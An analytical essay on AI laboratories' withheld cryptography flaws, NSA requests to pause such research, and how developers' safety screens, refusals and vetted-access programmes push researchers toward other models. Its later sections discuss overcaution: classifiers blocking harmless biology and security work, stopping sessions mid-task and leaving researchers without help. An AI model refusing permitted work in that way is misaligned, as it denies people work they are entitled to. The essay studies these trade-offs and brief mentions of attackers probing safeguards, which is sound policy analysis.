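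Outsiders cannot easily tell how serious the flaw is. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the laboratories have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes a December 2 notice in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, called the discoveries "a significant threat". On the same day, however, the NSA and two other federal bodies said that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be accurate if an attack is possible in principle but still too expensive for most attackers.

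Anthropic withheld some of its cryptography findings but published results on lattice cryptography on November 30. Goldwasser (2026) explains in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the new attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use today. The companies say the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to this work. Anthropic therefore seems to have separated its findings much as a hazard check should, releasing one with no near-term use to attackers and withholding one about systems that people rely on now.

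### Whether research paused

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency (summarized in Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Neither the NSA nor the companies have published the request, so its terms are known only through journalists' sources.

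Accounts differ on whether the companies complied. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people who say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all paused. One says Anthropic has been on hold since October, and both say Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause but that it is "unclear if all did". In the joint statement, the companies announce no pause and still say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before each release.

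These accounts may be compatible. A company could stop looking for new attacks and still test what a model can do before releasing it. Safeguards that keep internal models from developing attacks would also be close to a pause, even if the company didn't call them one. But displacement is harder to measure because nobody outside the laboratories knows how much work stopped.

If the reported dates are right, OpenAI reached its result around the time Anthropic stopped or soon afterwards, so Anthropic's restraint did not keep the finding from a rival with similar models for even two months.

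### Restrictions under consideration on December 6

Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA was considering three further measures:

- People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- AI companies would limit how far their customers can use models to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant finding from AI-backed code-breaking.

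The agency had shared these proposals with the companies, but Reuters could not determine whether they would become formal rules, who would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Constantin (2026) notes in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* that the government has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. According to Reuters, a clearance requirement could be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of many encryption programs.

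Under the first-look proposal, a government agency would see results before the public does, which is a form of output screening. Limits on customers are a form of access screening. Requiring clearances would go further than either by restricting who may do the research at all. American AI companies employ cryptographers from many countries, so they would have to seek exemptions or keep important projects for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

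OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that code-breaking was a "huge national security issue" and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that leading companies and independent experts think controls on research would harm national security.

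### The argument over delay

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, accepts that researchers should delay disclosure when a discovery threatens a system in use, to give others time to assess and repair it. But she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI laboratories, and that slowing legitimate work doesn't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so fewer attempts would also leave defenders less sure which systems are safe.

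The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The company may benefit if people worry about older encryption, but her argument should be judged on whether other countries can make the same discoveries.

That argument is a stronger objection to pausing research than to withholding a finding. If American laboratories stop looking for flaws, someone else may find one first, and defenders will get no warning. A laboratory that finds a flaw but keeps the method private can still tell people to replace the affected system. Anthropic and OpenAI take roughly this position. They cite Goldwasser's article and say that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, but they are keeping their methods secret.

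The case for withholding depends on how long it takes to replace vulnerable systems. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now, with critical systems finishing sooner. Google and Mozilla have sped up their moves too. NSA (2026) advised operators of national security systems to accelerate the change immediately, and PBS News' *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) describes industry support for the warning. If the laboratories published their methods before this work was finished, they would give attackers a head start.

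Otto (2026) adds in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect the attacks to improve. An attack that takes too many resources today may therefore become practical before the last systems switch to the new encryption.

Withholding a finding also protects some old secrets after defenders have switched methods, because an eavesdropper may have recorded encrypted messages years earlier, and upgrading the system now doesn't protect those copies. This doesn't apply to signatures, since forging a new one with the old method is of little use once everyone rejects that method.

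VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to break encryption. This is an argument for pausing the research rather than just withholding its findings, because a withheld finding can still be stolen. But if China would soon find the flaw on its own, a pause would mainly delay the American warning about it.

### How soon others might find the same result

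The disagreement is therefore largely about how soon another group would find a withheld result on its own, which is called independent rediscovery. Secrecy would give defenders time to replace most vulnerable systems if a hostile group needed three years to rediscover the result, but very little time if it needed two weeks.

A result from October 2026 suggests that the gap between leading laboratories can be very short. 3-SAT is a logic puzzle in which one tries to make a long list of short conditions true at once. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the time needed to solve its hardest cases must grow exponentially with the size of the puzzle. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model discovered a faster algorithm on October 16. OpenAI released its own AI-generated refutation of the hypothesis on October 26, according to the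 New York Times article *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026).

OpenAI must have found its proof before it published, so if Anthropic was first, the gap was under ten days. If OpenAI was first, the gap could have been longer. The dates reported for the elliptic curve findings are even less precise, since "October" and "November" could be one day apart or almost two months. The word "reproduced" might also suggest that OpenAI knew something about Anthropic's result, although the companies say they made their discoveries separately.

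Neither case shows that a less capable developer would catch up as fast. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had withstood human attempts to refute it since around 2000, yet two laboratories overturned it in the same month, probably because both had recently built models good enough for the problem. A developer whose model is well below that level could run it thousands of times and find nothing. It would first have to build or obtain a better model, then spend time searching with it.

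HAWK is an example of how much capability matters. Mythos took less than three days of work to find an attack that human reviewers had missed for two years. Earlier research had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics would permit an attack, but nobody had shown how to find one.

General rankings may also understate how far other developers trail in cryptography, since Anthropic and OpenAI found the withheld weaknesses with unreleased models. One of Reuters' sources compared the nearly two months that Anthropic had lost with estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind. That comparison probably overstates the loss. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 during the same period, so its models kept improving even if its code-breaking work stopped. Chinese researchers could still gain ground in cryptography if they kept working while the Americans waited.

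Known gaps are also a biased sample. A gap can be measured only after the second discovery, so the sample leaves out findings nobody else has reached yet. Famous problems are overrepresented as well, because several laboratories try them with each new model, while a flaw in an obscure industrial cipher might go unnoticed for years.

But once a capable model is available, the search may take little money, specialist knowledge or computing power. Each of Anthropic's July results cost roughly $100,000 at the prices customers pay for its models. The researcher who guided the HAWK project was not an expert in lattice cryptography. The AES project produced a billion output tokens. At the rough rate of 1,000 tokens a second assumed earlier for an H100 chip, a server with eight chips could generate them in about a day and a half, so a limit on renting large computing clusters would hardly affect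 a project of this size.

Hints can shorten the search further. Anyone who read the December announcements learned that a flaw exists, that it is mathematical and that it does not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Press reports then named elliptic curves. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes search after hearing a rumour of success, and a foreign laboratory could likewise begin a search after reading these announcements.

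A group that finds an attack also has to check it. Two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result, because nobody can run the full attack. Checking the HAWK attack was much easier, since running the program shows whether it recovers a key. This makes withholding less effective, because the attacks that work in practice are also the quickest for a rival to confirm.

A laboratory could estimate how long others would take to rediscover a particular flaw by testing whether its own older models and the best open-weight models can find it, running them all on its own secure servers. If a six-month-old model finds the flaw, a rival six months behind probably can too. Published flaws are less useful for this test because newer models may have been trained on the answer. *CryptanalysisBench*, a set of ciphers that Anthropic built with academics in Zurich, Tel Aviv and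 Berlin, could provide a rougher estimate by showing how quickly other models are improving at cryptanalysis.

### When delay gives defenders enough time

Suppose a laboratory finds a flaw in October and defenders could replace the affected systems in eight months, by June. If the laboratory publishes immediately and attackers can use the method at once, those systems are exposed for eight months. If it warns defenders but withholds the method, exposure starts only when a hostile group rediscovers the flaw. The length of exposure is then

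**time needed to fix − time until hostile rediscovery**

or zero if rediscovery takes longer than the fix.

Secrecy can also slow the defenders. Engineers who can't examine a flaw may not know which systems to change first, and their managers may doubt the expense is justified. The last column below includes an assumed two-month delay to the fix for this reason. All the figures are illustrative.

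| Hostile rediscovery after | Exposure if defenders work at full speed | Exposure if secrecy slows them by two months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7 months | 9 months |
| 5 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 10 months | 0 | 0 |

Withholding works best in the bottom row, where defenders finish before attackers find the flaw. It still helps when rediscovery takes five months, because both figures are below the eight months of exposure that follow immediate publication. Withholding does harm in the top right cell, because secrecy delays the defenders by two months and the attackers by only one.

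A delay of two months is plausible. By the reported dates, Anthropic found its flaw in October, but most companies heard nothing official until December 2. For at least a month, they could have started replacing systems but had no particular reason to hurry. A public warning without technical details is meant to get defenders to act while keeping the method from attackers, but attackers also learn from it where to look.

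Anthropic and OpenAI may have made their findings about a month apart, but the second discovery exposed nobody because both companies withheld their methods and reported to the same government. The top row therefore does not describe their case. The period that matters ends when someone uses, sells or publishes the flaw.

Several groups searching at once would probably rediscover a withheld flaw sooner than one group would. If one hostile group has a 5% chance of finding the flaw in any month, its average wait is 20 months. With ten such groups working independently, the average wait for the first success is about two and a half months. In practice their chances are probably linked, because a new open-weight model could give all ten the same ability on the same day. Defenders might then see no rediscoveries for a year, followed by several in a week.

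The danger of each month of exposure also depends on who can carry out the attack. At first, only a few governments can launch an attack that needs vast computing power, and criminals may have to wait until someone finds a way to do it with less. A hospital or a small bank might therefore have longer to prepare than a foreign ministry.

### Rediscovery without displacement

It would be rediscovery if a Chinese laboratory found the elliptic curve flaw through work it had already planned, but displacement if a cryptographer left a paused American laboratory to finish the same project abroad.

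Suppose a screen catches 80% of a batch's hazard, but rivals would soon rediscover enough of the withheld work that 40% of its harm happens anyway. The screen then prevents 48% of the batch's expected harm, before accounting for displacement. With the earlier values of r = 0.3 and k = 0.8, direct risk rises from 0.39 to about 0.64. If rivals rediscovered everything at once, the screen would prevent nothing, but rediscovery alone can't push the total above 1, the level of risk without a screen. The screen could still make matters worse in other ways, for example by slowing defenders or strengthening a careless developer.

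Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that the NSA's effort was doomed because foreign companies would freely do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. If those companies would have done the research anyway, he is describing rediscovery, which is a reason to expect the restrictions to achieve less. To show that the restrictions add risk through displacement, he would need evidence that some foreign work began, grew or gained staff because of them.

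Reuters' sources describe frustration among AI researchers and cryptographers, but as of December 7, no report on the pause had named a person who had left or a project that had moved. The stem cell researcher who thought about leaving Germany every day but stayed suggests that frustration is a weak sign of movement. The absence of reports is also weak evidence that nobody has moved, because the pauses were at most about two months old and had been secret for most of that time. Someone who left with knowledge of a hidden flaw would also have good reasons not to talk about it.

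Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the strongest American laboratories, have reportedly paused together. A researcher who wanted to continue at the frontier could not simply move from one to another, and few other places have comparable models. Research seems more likely to move abroad if the clearance proposal becomes a rule, because it would exclude foreign cryptographers who already know the field and have colleagues in their own countries.

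The new safeguards on commercial models could also displace academic research on ciphers. A university team that wants to test a cipher before anyone adopts it has to try to break it, and if Claude refuses to help, the team can run an open-weight model instead. The academics who helped build *CryptanalysisBench*, and others who use it, would be good people to ask about this, because they were using leading models to study ciphers before the restrictions began.

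## Screening choices that raise or lower displacement

If Claude refuses to help a university team test a cipher, the team has a reason to download an open-weight model. The team has less reason if the developer can recognize the work as research and clear it within a day. Developers decide how many harmless projects their screens stop (w in the risk formula). How they treat the people they refuse also affects r, the share of stopped work that moves. Most changes that keep researchers from leaving let a little more hazard through, which lowers q, the share of hazard that screening catches.

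### Precision

A more precise screen stops fewer safe projects and catches the same hazards, so w falls and q stays the same. Anthropic describes an obstacle to greater precision in its account of Fable's biology classifier. The classifier deliberately blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely harmless but resemble dangerous ones, partly because people with bad intentions can disguise a dangerous task as ordinary research. Narrowing the margin helps honest users but leaves less room for the classifier's mistakes.

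The August update reduced this margin by cutting biology fallbacks by about 85%. It mostly let through everyday questions, few of which would have become research projects anywhere, and w hardly changed for professional biologists. If w had also fallen by 85%, the strict screen in the worked example would have stopped under 4% of projects instead of 25%.

Comparing two versions of one model gives a better sign of progress. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists test scores for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests agents on scientific research, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered the score by less than one percentage point. The drop could still be large in virology if few of the tasks involve it.

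The timing of false alarms matters as well as their frequency. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that, while Anthropic was tuning Fable's safeguards, users complained that harmless requests triggered them and that some sessions stopped mid-task. A false alarm near the end of a long agent run probably drives away more users than one at the start, because by then the user has paid for most of the work and has plans, code and results that another model could continue from.

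### Speed and appeal

A correct screening decision is useless if it comes too late. Hugging Face needed its attack logs analysed within hours, so a week-long review would have been no better than a refusal.

If 10% of the researchers still waiting for review take their projects somewhere with weaker controls each week, a one-week review would displace 10% of the projects that the developer would eventually have approved. A four-week review would displace 34%, and a sixteen-week review would displace 81% (1 − 0.9^16).

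Waits can also grow much faster than workloads. In the simplest queueing model, with one reviewer and applications arriving at random, the average time from application to decision is

1 ÷ (applications the reviewer can finish per week − applications arriving per week).

A reviewer who can finish ten applications a week takes half a week on average to return each one when eight arrive per week, and two weeks when 9.5 arrive. So 19% more applications make the wait four times as long. A stricter threshold therefore raises w directly and can also raise r by lengthening the queue, unless the developer hires more reviewers.

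Professional biologists have waited much longer than two weeks for Anthropic's best model. The company launched Fable in June with almost all biology blocked. In August it said it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, built with the US government, to give life scientists access to Mythos. In early September the programme was still invitation-only and limited to selected American organizations, according to R&D World. By November Anthropic was inviting life scientists to apply. Biologists without an invitation therefore had no way to get this access for at least roughly three months after the June launch.

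A user who thinks Fable has wrongly blocked a request can report it with a "Send feedback" button. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that these reports help the company narrow its safeguards. That helps future users, but the person who sent the report doesn't get a ruling on the blocked request. They can edit the message and try again, accept an answer from Opus, or go elsewhere. An appeal with a promised decision date would give them a reason to wait.

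Appeals can make screening less safe because people with dangerous projects can appeal too. If they all appealed, and reviewers wrongly approved 5% of the blocked hazard, the strict screen's q would fall from 0.85 to 0.81. That would remove most of its advantage over the moderate screen, which catches 80%. Developers could reduce this risk by offering quick appeals in low-hazard fields and slower, more careful ones in fields such as virology.

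### Visible reasons for a refusal

Telling people why they were refused mainly affects r. Fable users see a notice when the model switches, but the cause may be a file or search result rather than anything they typed. A researcher who knows which file caused the block can remove it and carry on. Without that information, the researcher may conclude that the model can't do the job.

Explaining why a request was blocked also helps an attacker find the limits of what the classifier allows. One compromise is to always name the broad category, but identify the passage that triggered the block only where a mistake would do little harm. Anthropic charges for some blocked biology requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, which makes probing cost money. A biologist whose harmless question is blocked pays the same charge, which may give them a reason to switch to another developer.

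Explanations alone probably won't keep many users from leaving, since the chatbot users in Pasch's study seemed to object mostly to getting nothing useful. The loss of trust caused by Fable's hidden limits is a stronger argument for making limits visible.

### Redaction and delayed release

A developer that holds finished research can redact part of it or delay its release. With redaction, the university group might receive the paper and the list of proteins but not the program that designed them. The group could still make its diagnostic kits, so it would have little reason to commission the work again elsewhere. Redaction lowers w in such cases, but it also lowers q if a reader can rebuild the missing part. AI agents make this more likely because they can fill a gap in days that would once have taken a specialist months. A developer could check by running the best open-weight model on its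 own secure servers, giving it the redacted paper, and asking it for the program.

Redaction also fails if the developer can't get the missing part to people with a good reason to have it. In December 2011, a US biosecurity board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave the methods out of two papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. Officials hoped to send the full details to scientists and health agencies that needed them, but had no workable system for deciding who qualified. The board reversed its advice after seeing revised versions, and the journals published both papers in full in 2012.

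The protection a delay gives depends on how much the danger shrinks during it. If full withholding would catch a share q of the hazard, and a share s of the harm is still possible when the delay ends, a delayed release catches q × (1 − s). For a software flaw that defenders have mostly repaired by the release date, s might be 0.1, so if q is 85%, the delay would catch about 77%. For a method of making a virus more contagious, s is close to 1 because defenders can't patch the human body as they can software, so the delay mainly postpones the harm.

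Customers can plan around a date, so a fixed delay should lead fewer of them to leave than an open-ended one. Anthropic used a short delay for its attack on HAWK, which it reported to the designers in June and published in July. The designers needed time to respond, but no one was using HAWK yet, so nobody had to replace a working system.

### Trusted access

Trusted access lets vetted people past a screen that stays strict for everyone else. It lowers w because the vetted people's projects go ahead. It should also lower r, since researchers who expect to qualify have a reason to wait. Anthropic and OpenAI each run several such programmes.

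| Programme | Who it is for | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing | Organizations that secure critical software | Claude Mythos |
| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program | Vetted security teams, in three tiers | Opus, Sonnet and Mythos models that block less security work |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards |
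| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Vetted organizations doing biology research | OpenAI's mainline models for approved biology work |
| OpenAI: GPT-Rosalind | Eligible life-science organizations | OpenAI's specialized life-science model |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Trusted testers | The model's strongest cybersecurity capabilities |

Anthropic relies on vetting for security work more than the abilities of its general models might suggest. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on its generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because people can use the same skills to find flaws whether they want to repair them or attack them. Since October, security teams have been able to apply for whichever of the three tiers suits their work.

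All six programmes give people a model, so they are a form of access screening. The nearest equivalent for finished research is Anthropic's decision to give the US government and industry partners advance copies of its July cipher papers.

**How many people get in.** Project Glasswing had about 200 organizations in more than 15 countries by June 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude 'Fable 5' Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. The companies are vaguer about biology. In August, Anthropic mentioned only its "first participants". OpenAI called the initial version of GPT-Rosalind a limited release, and its *Request access* form warned applicants that it might not be able to admit them yet. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* reports that OpenAI would initially limit Astra's most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers,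 but doesn't say how many there were or how OpenAI chose them.

When OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April, it reserved access for organizations that work to improve human health, do legitimate life-science research and have strong security and governance, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Under the terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must prove their identity and affiliation, and their research must fit their institution's mission. OpenAI also asks them to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders who abuse their access, and a named person responsible for watching for such abuse. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected misuse or unauthorized access. Most must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim because someone used their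 credentials in breach of the terms. OpenAI can end access at its sole discretion, without a refund.

Screening requirements can leave out small groups and independent researchers. A large drug company already has security staff and lawyers, but a four-person university group may have nobody to name as the lead on insider threats and can't easily divide sensitive duties among its members. An independent researcher has no institution. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, another route to access, accepts only selected institutions that have a service agreement with the company. On the program's page, OpenAI acknowledges that standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

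Displacement also depends on which countries a programme admits users from. Anthropic's life-science programme began with American organizations. When the US government relaxed its export controls on Mythos 5 in late June, DIGIT reports, a group of American organizations regained access first, while Glasswing's international partners were still waiting. OpenAI has opened access more widely abroad. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) says that eligible organizations worldwide have been able to use the model since September 11. Foreign laboratories that fail to qualify are also the ones most likely to have collaborators, rented servers or local models outside American control. A programme that admits mostly Americans could therefore leave r high among everyone else.

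Some organizations, such as hospitals or drug companies, may refuse the conditions for using Mythos, which include letting Anthropic keep their prompts and answers for 30 days by default. Anthropic is developing a system that runs its safety checks on data stored by the customer. Until that system is ready, eligible cybersecurity customers who already had an exemption from data retention can keep the exemption for Mythos 5.2.

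Developers don't have to offer their strongest model to everyone they admit. On a test of designing proteins that bind to a target, a task very close to the university group's project, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and the weaker Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. For that task, Opus with looser safeguards would give the group nearly everything it needs, and a developer could probably admit far more small laboratories to Opus than to Mythos. The difference is larger in cybersecurity, where Mythos scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and Opus scored 67.6%.

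Low prices can also keep a laboratory from leaving. In August, Anthropic offered academic and nonprofit research groups 10,000 subscriptions, free or discounted for one year. Biologists and chemists who take one are still limited to Opus-class models for their research, but a small group that gets Opus free has less reason to set up its own server.

Vetting mostly examines institutions, and a dangerous person can work at a respectable one. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though he died before any trial. Trusted access therefore lowers q slightly. Logging and the 24-hour reporting rule might catch some misuse by insiders, but only after the insiders have received help.

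### The worked example with vetted access

Suppose the developer keeps its strict screen and adds a vetting programme. The share of projects it stops falls from 25% to 9%, and q falls only from 0.85 to 0.84. With r still at 0.3 and k at 0.8, total risk is

**R = 1 − 0.84 × 0.76 + 0.09 × 0.3 × b = 0.362 + 0.027b**

| Strengthening effect (b) | Moderate screening | Strict screening | Strict screening with vetted access |
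|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 8.6 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.59 |

With vetted access, strict screening is worse than moderate screening only when b exceeds about 2.5, up from 0.63 without it, and worse than no screening only when b exceeds about 24, up from 8.6. In the batch of 722 papers, the strict screen would stop about 65 instead of 180, and about 19 would move instead of 54. Adding vetted access lowers total risk when b is above about 0.16. Below that, it raises the risk slightly, though a developer might accept this for the sake of the research.

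These figures assume very good vetting. The programme admits 64% of the projects the strict screen would have stopped, but only about 1% of the hazard it would have caught. If careless vetting lowered q to 0.80, the strict screen would catch no more hazard than the moderate one and still stop nearly twice as many projects.

The result also depends on who remains outside. If harmless projects by small and foreign laboratories moved at a rate of 50% instead of 30%, strict screening would become worse than moderate screening at a b of about 1.0. A moderate screen could also have a vetting programme. If vetting cut the share of projects stopped from 5% to 1.8%, at the same cost of one percentage point of q, the threshold would be about 1.8 instead of 2.5. Vetting still helps the strict screen more, because without vetting that screen stops many more safe projects.

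### Common standards among developers

A refused researcher gains nothing by switching to another company that would refuse the same request. If the leading developers agreed on which research is too dangerous to help with or release, r should fall. b should also fall, since a company would find it harder to win customers by being careless. Developers could share definitions of hazardous work, test questions for classifiers and rules for vetting. The severity scale for jailbreaks that Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google is a start, although it deals with failures of safeguards and doesn't set out which research those safeguards should cover.

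All the companies might prefer that everyone screen carefully rather than nobody, but each could gain business by being slightly more lenient than the rest. A shared screening standard therefore needs a way to check compliance, such as outside testers who send every developer the same requests.

Shared rules also spread mistakes. If each company screens in its own way, a biologist wrongly refused by one may still get help from another that is just as careful. If they all use the same faulty definition, the biologist can only give up or run an open-weight model.

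Some invented figures show why that matters. Suppose that of every 100 hazardous projects a developer stops, 18 move to rival closed models and 12 to open-weight models. With the earlier illustrative values of k, 0.5 for a rival laboratory and 1.2 for a capable open model, the share of harm that returns is

0.18 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 1.2 = 0.234.

Suppose the rivals adopt the same standard and refuse all 18. If six of those turn to open weights and the rest stop, r falls from 30% to 18%, but the returning harm falls only to 0.216. If eight or more turn to open weights, the returning harm is higher than it was before the companies agreed. A common standard works best for research that only closed models can do, because refused users have nowhere else to take it.

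### The antitrust dispute

Agreements between competitors can break the law even when the companies have good motives. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

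US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that independently choose similar rules haven't broken it, but plaintiffs can use meetings and public statements to try to prove an agreement. Saying that the agreement protects the public may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the society could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

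The subscribers' lawsuit is about the pace of AI development, and a common screening standard would restrict much less. Sharing test questions and definitions of hazards probably carries the least legal risk. An agreement never to serve certain customers would be riskier because it could look like a boycott. A shared list of refused users could too, though it would do the most to stop people from trying one company after another. The legal risk is also lower if a government sets the standard and each company complies separately.

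Regulators could publish guidance on which kinds of cooperation they would not challenge, but private plaintiffs like the subscribers could still sue. In the meantime, a cautious legal department may advise against even harmless coordination, which leaves r higher than necessary.

### Why the standards don't reach downloaded models

A common standard binds companies that operate a model, but only the user operates a downloaded copy. If Z.ai and Moonshot joined a standard, it would cover their hosted services and their next releases, but not the copies of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded.

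Those copies set a minimum for r. Whatever the closed developers agree to, anyone with suitable hardware can still use downloaded models for the work those models can do. The minimum rises each time a better open model appears, and a standard can slow that only if it also covers what developers remove or test before releasing weights. Cloud companies that rent out chips could be asked to check their customers, and American chip rules already restrict some large rentals to Chinese companies. But customer checks would miss anyone who doesn't rent, such as a university running a model on its own server.

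Strict screening by closed developers improves safety less and drives away more people when open models already do the work well. A developer could reasonably relax its screening for that work and keep the strictest checks for research that still needs a frontier model. After each major open release, it would have to check again which work open models do well.

### What a developer could measure

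How these choices affect r is not known. Developers could learn a good deal from their own records, but each of the obvious measurements can be misleading.

The false-positive rate by field shows where a screen blocks the most safe work, but the result depends on who defines "safe". Anthropic says that, as of September, biology was among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates. At the time, it was advising professional biologists not to use Fable for research. Both can be true because Anthropic's rules treat virology and drug design as material to block, so refusing a vaccine researcher doesn't count as an error. To learn about displacement, the company would need outside biologists to judge which of the blocked projects would have been safe.

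A developer could truthfully report false alarms as a share of safe papers or as a share of flagged papers, and the two rates can be very different. In the earlier batch of 722 papers, the classifier wrongly flagged 36 of the 717 safe papers, or 5%. It flagged 40 papers in total, so 90% of its flags were false alarms.

An average review time based only on completed reviews leaves out everyone still waiting. Suppose ten laboratories apply for access, six get an answer in nine days on average, and four are still waiting after three months. The developer would report an average of nine days. The share of all applicants who get an answer within two weeks, which is at most 60% here, is harder to inflate. Reviewers could still raise it by quickly refusing difficult cases, so the developer should also publish approval rates.

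Developers could also test the effect of review speed by randomly assigning low-hazard projects to a two-day review or the ordinary queue, then comparing how many are still active a month later. The difference would show how much waiting drives people away, at least among ordinary researchers.

A researcher who stops asking about a project after a refusal may have abandoned it, but may also have finished it, opened a second account or moved to another model. Some will return to the idea a year later. The records also miss people who never asked, such as a biologist who has heard that Fable refuses everything and goes straight to an open model.

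**Follow-up with refused users.** Asking people where they took their work is the most direct way to estimate r, but many won't answer. Suppose a developer contacts 100 refused researchers, 20 reply, and ten of those say they moved. The rate among those who replied is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on what the other 80 did. People who left for a competitor may have little interest in helping the developer that refused them, while those who are still annoyed may be the most likely to reply. The developer also has to ask which model they now use and who runs it, because a researcher who moved to an equally careful developer has not been displaced.
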